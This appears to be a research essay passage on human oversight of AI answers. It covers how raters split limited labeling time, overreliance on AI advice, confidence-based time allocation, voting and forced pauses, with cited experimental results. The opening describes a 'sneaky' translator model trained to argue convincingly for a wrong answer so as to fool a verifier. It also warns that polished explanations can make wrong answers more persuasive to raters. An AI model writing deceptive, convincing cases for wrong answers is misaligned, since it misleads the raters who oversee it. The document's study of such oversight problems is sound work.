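They first trained a solver only to get answers right and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, and lost reward if it changed the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and had to write a convincing case for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier learned from the text of both versions over repeated rounds.

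| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee point out that their version of that game gave the model no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score.

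The researchers did not test the translations on people. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured. That should help a rater who has 45 seconds, but a tidy explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator's job was to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong. To find out whether the translations help, researchers would have to give timed raters both correct and incorrect ones and count how many of the incorrect ones they approve.

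## How should a fixed amount of labeling time be divided?

When total rater time is fixed, spending more time on one item leaves less for the others. A developer has to decide which items get more time and whether several people should judge the same item. A delay that makes raters more careful is worthwhile only if the added care is worth more than the other items they could have checked in that time.

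### Giving more time to doubtful items

Suppose a developer has 200 minutes to label 100 items with the assistant from the earlier illustration. A rater who spends T minutes on an item with wrong advice catches and fixes the error with probability q(T), which is 0% at half a minute, 42% at two minutes and 62% at three and a half. The assistant now also marks each answer as high or low confidence. Half of its answers are high confidence, and 95% of those are correct, compared with 55% of the low-confidence answers.

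Raters who spend two minutes on every item reach 97.1% on the sure items and 74.0% on the unsure ones, an average of 85.6%. If they instead spend half a minute on each sure item and three and a half minutes on each unsure one, they reach 95.0% and 83.0%, an average of 89.0%. The uneven split does better because wrong advice is nine times as common among the unsure items.

If the confidence signal carries no information, so that the advice is right 75% of the time whether or not the assistant is sure, the same uneven split gives 82.8% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for an even split. Checking catches the most errors per minute at the start, so reducing the time on half the items misses more errors than the extra time on the other half catches.

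| Minutes per sure item | Minutes per unsure item | Accuracy with the useful signal | Accuracy with the worthless signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 88.3% | 84.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 89.0% | 82.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 89.9% | 83.3% |

In the last row, the developer accepts the sure answers without showing them to anyone. This saves the half minute of reading, but nobody would notice if the signal stopped working. A split of one and three minutes is a reasonable compromise because it gives about four-fifths of the half-minute split's benefit with less than half of its possible loss.

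The half-minute split beats the even one only if the AI is wrong at least 2.1 times as often on unsure items as on sure ones. A developer can estimate this ratio by having someone carefully check a sample of each kind.

### Does extra time weaken the pull of the AI's answer?

The main experiments on this idea come from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They treat reliance on advice as anchoring, and describe it with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

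P(answer | evidence, advice) ∝ P(evidence | answer)^α × P(advice | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

The last term is the person's prior belief. All three exponents equal 1 for a rational person, but β is above 1 for an anchored person, who gives the advice too much weight.

For example, suppose the evidence favors "fail" by 4 to 1, the AI recommends "pass", and the AI is right 70% of the time. Its advice favors "pass" by 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1, so a rational person with no prior opinion would choose "fail". With β equal to 2, the advice counts as the square of those odds, about 5.4 to 1, so the person chooses "pass".

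Rastogi and colleagues expected people to adjust more from the AI's answer when they had more time, because adjusting takes effort. In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. The workers practiced on 15 students with feedback, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate.

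Each person then judged 36 students in four blocks. Each block had a different time limit per student (10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds), in random order, and nobody could move on before the time ran out. In each block, the researchers reversed two correct AI predictions, choosing cases of medium difficulty that participants should have been able to judge for themselves.

People rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds, so overreliance fell from 52% to 33%. The trend was statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise.

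On the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every limit, even though it was wrong about a quarter of them. Extra time helped with errors that people knew enough to recognize, and there is no sign that it helped with the rest.

### Testing an uneven split

Rastogi and colleagues then derived a rule for dividing the time. They assumed that people's own judgment is better than the AI's when its confidence is low and worse when its confidence is high, and that more time therefore raises accuracy on low-confidence items and lowers it on high-confidence ones. Under that assumption, the best policy gives high-confidence items the shortest allowed time and low-confidence items the rest. The researchers still recommend some time for high-confidence items, in case the AI's confidence is misleading.

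They tested the policy with 479 people, using the same task and 40 new students. Participants again had ten facts about each student, but the AI had only seven, so people could have information the AI lacked. The AI's confidence was low for half the students, and its overall accuracy was 60%.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
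| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Dividing the time unevenly did not raise overall accuracy. People who also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low caught significantly more of the errors it made when its confidence was low. But nobody saw the confidence labels with equal time limits, so the labels alone might have produced this improvement.

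Without the labels, people who had more time for items the AI was unsure about agreed with it on 84% of the items it was confident about, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people spent so long looking at the AI's weakest predictions that they came to distrust it generally.

The confidence signal may also have been too weak. The AI was right on 70% of the confident items, which implies about 50% on the others, so its error rate was only 1.7 times as high when it was unsure. At that ratio, giving confident items half a minute and the others three and a half minutes would do worse than an even split in the illustration. The real time limits and learning curves were different, so this is only a possible explanation.

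Hiding the AI's advice when it is unsure might work better than giving people more time. On items where the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds and no advice were right 61.8% of the time. The best group with advice also had 25 seconds on those items and was right 43.8% of the time. But hiding the advice would also remove some help where the AI was unsure but right, so overall accuracy could rise or fall.

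### Several quick judgments instead of one slow one

A developer can also divide the time among several people. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016), workers watched images go by at ten per second and pressed a key when they saw, for example, a dog. The instructions told them to expect mistakes. People pressed the key about 0.4 seconds late, so the researchers showed each person the images in a different order and used a statistical model to infer which image prompted each press.

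The table compares this method with ordinary majority votes among three people working at their own pace. Precision is the share of selected items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that people found.

| Task | Ordinary method, 3 people | Quick method | Precision, ordinary and quick | Recall, ordinary and quick | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
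| Finding images | 1.7 seconds each | 5 people, 0.1 seconds each | 97%, 97% | 96%, 81% | 10 times |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.3 seconds each | 5 people, 0.25 seconds each | 93%, 94% | 97%, 84% | 10 times |
| Finding synonyms | 6.2 seconds each | 5 people, 0.6 seconds each | 89%, 88% | 94%, 86% | 6 times |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.3 seconds each | 2 people, 2 seconds each | 96%, 95% | 94%, 81% | 11 times |

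Quick judging missed more items than the ordinary method but was about as precise. That suits a developer who wants a thousand pictures of dogs and has millions of images to search. When ten people judged each image quickly, recall in the image task matched the ordinary method's 96%, and the work still took a fifth as long.

The method did badly when people had to react to images without a dog. Recall was 31% at ten images per second, and Krishna and colleagues had to slow the images to two per second to reach 90%, which cut the time saving to a factor of two. A person can notice a dog at a glance but has to look over the whole picture to rule one out. Confirming that an AI's answer contains no errors is more like ruling out a dog, so it probably would not see the method's large time savings.

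In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) studied a slower task, in which online workers judged how relevant a document was to a search topic. In one experiment, they kept the total time per document at about 150 seconds and varied how many workers shared it. They combined the judgments by majority vote and compared them with expert labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when agreement is perfect.

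| Judgments per document | Seconds each | Agreement, US workers | Agreement, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 16.7 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The scores are uneven, but five or six judgments of 25 to 30 seconds each gave the best results. Both 25 very quick judgments and three slow ones did worse.

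Maddalena and colleagues also found that time limits could improve quality. This seems to contradict the speed–accuracy trade-off, but a minimum viewing time may have helped more than the maximum. In the fixed-total experiment, workers could not answer until the viewing time was over. Workers without a limit took a median of only about 13 seconds per document, so a 30-second "limit" made most people look for longer. When workers had at most 30 seconds but could answer early, agreement was 0.47 in the US and 0.48 in India, about the same as with no limit (0.50 and 0.47).

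Fixed viewing times also make pay more predictable. Crowd workers often earn a flat rate based on an estimated completion time. Lim and Huang (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, cite one case where variation in working speed led to 168% overpayment and another where it led to 16% underpayment. They propose limiting how long workers can view each image.

### When voting stops working

Splitting labeling time among several people makes sense once more time would improve one person's accuracy only slightly. Voting works best when people make different mistakes. In the earlier illustration, a rater without AI is right about 60% of the time after one minute. If five such raters make independent errors, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, while one rater with all five minutes is right 82% of the time. With 30 minutes available, the majority vote of three people with ten minutes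 each is right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for one person using all 30 minutes.

Voting is less useful when everyone sees the same advice. With the assistant that is right 75% of the time, a rater who has one minute catches only 18% of the wrong advice. A majority of five such raters catches 4%, because at least three of them have to notice the same error.

| Use of five minutes | Wrong advice caught | Accuracy |
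|---|---|---|
| Five assisted raters, one minute each, majority vote | 4% | 76% |
| One assisted rater, five minutes | 72% | 93% |

Although the five raters check independently, their vote is less accurate than a single assisted rater with one minute, who gets 79%. When each rater misses more than half of the wrong advice, the majority usually outvotes those who catch it. Voting helps when raters catch more than half of the wrong advice, or when they often overrule right advice by mistake, an error this model leaves out.

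The same problem can occur with real votes. In the theme-labeling experiment, labels chosen by at least three of five workers overlapped far more with GPT-4's labels when the workers had seen its suggestions. Weighting votes by confidence does not solve the problem either, because participants in Bowman's experiment sometimes confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

The developer could send an item for a careful check whenever any rater objects, instead of taking a majority. In the illustration, at least one of the five raters would object to 62% of the wrong advice. The checks would take time, and false objections would trigger more of them. The developer could also hide the advice from some raters, so that their mistakes are less likely to match the AI's.

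### Paying for a pause

Developers can also spend time discouraging raters from accepting advice too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this. In the first, people waited 30 seconds for the AI's advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the second, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. In the third, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

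The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time about which ingredient to remove, and it explained its suggested replacements. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove, with the three interventions combined.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with an intervention |
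|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The interventions reduced overreliance by 16 points but raised overall accuracy by only 1 point. Accuracy improved by 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. The smaller overall gain implies that people did roughly 5 points worse when the AI was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) also stress that reliance on AI and decision quality differ, and this experiment shows why a developer should measure both.

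The three interventions did not differ significantly, so the result does not show whether waiting or answering first works better. People also tended to dislike the designs that most reduced overreliance. On the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly did better on the meals the AI got wrong.

A 30-second wait adds a lot of time to short tasks. Participants averaged 15 minutes for 26 questions and some questionnaires, or about 35 seconds per question. With 100 items and 200 minutes, the waits would take up to 50 minutes, a quarter of the total. In the illustration with 75% accurate advice, cutting the time per item from two minutes to one and a half would lower accuracy from 85.6% to 82.9%. The wait therefore has to improve accuracy by almost 3 points to make up for the lost time, unless raters use it to work on the problem.

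Buçinca and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2019) as evidence that delaying a recommendation can improve outcomes. Such a delay comes before the advice, whereas Rastogi and colleagues gave people extra time after showing it. The title of Park's paper refers to an improvement in how well users judged the algorithm's accuracy, which does not necessarily make their final answers better.

How much time an initial answer adds depends on the task. Under a timer, people solving the alien puzzles took 14 seconds longer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice first, and they scored only 0.02 points higher. But according to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time between the two orders. If people would think the problem through anyway, recording their answer first adds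 little work.

### Fitting the help to the person

Slowing everyone down wastes the time of raters who already check carefully. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used planted errors to find the people who needed different help (*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*). In their first experiment, 147 people solved alien puzzles for 20 minutes with a soft one-minute timer. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle came with deliberately bad advice.

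Two of these planted errors were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether a participant was in the half that relied more on the AI. Easy puzzles worked better for this than hard ones, where even careful people may defer to the AI. Response times and personality questionnaires did not improve the prediction.

People took about six minutes to reach the second planted error, on the seventh puzzle. If all seven puzzles took equally long, the two test puzzles used about 1.7 minutes, or 9% of the session. That share would be much smaller for a rater who stays on a project for weeks, though the researchers expect people would need testing again on a new task.

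In the second half of the session, the personalized policy showed more reliant people the AI's advice before they answered if the AI was certain, and gave them no advice if it was uncertain. Less reliant people mostly saw the advice before answering, but on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, they had to answer before seeing it. The researchers compared this policy with giving each group the other's policy, and with always showing advice before people answered.

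| Help in the second half | More reliant: score relative to the AI | Seconds per puzzle | Less reliant: score relative to the AI | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | +0.04 | 27 | +0.03 | 42 |
| The other group's policy | +0.02 | 36 | 0.00 | 42 |
| Always advice first | −0.03 | 26 | +0.08 | 46 |

More reliant people scored 0.07 points higher with personalized help than with advice-first help, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They took only about 1.5 seconds longer per puzzle. Less reliant people scored highest when advice always came first, although differences between policies in that group could easily be due to chance.

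In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues personalized the help as soon as people had seen two planted errors. More reliant people were more accurate with personalized help than under the other policies, while less reliant people did about equally well under every policy. On average, people worked at least as fast with personalized help as with the alternatives.

These results depend on an unusually good confidence signal. The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when it recommended a wrong medicine, so hiding its uncertain advice removed all of its completely wrong answers. A real model is sometimes confidently wrong and sometimes unsure of a right answer, so the same policy would show some wrong advice and hide some useful advice.

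More recently, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, reduced overreliance by adapting forced pauses to changes in a person's trust instead of using them throughout. This could take much less time than pausing on every item. With 100 items, a 30-second pause on every fifth item would take 10 minutes instead of 50.

The experiments by Rastogi, Buçinca and Swaroop used simple statistical models or simulated advice, whose errors differ from those in a long chatbot answer. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* comes closer, with a method that learns when to offer each person a language model's help on language tasks. To compare ways of dividing labeling time, researchers could give several groups the same language-model answers and the same total time. One group would spend equal time on every answer, another would spend more on answers with low model confidence, and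 a third would use part of the time for pauses. The comparison should cover the whole batch, including any answers a group had no time to check.
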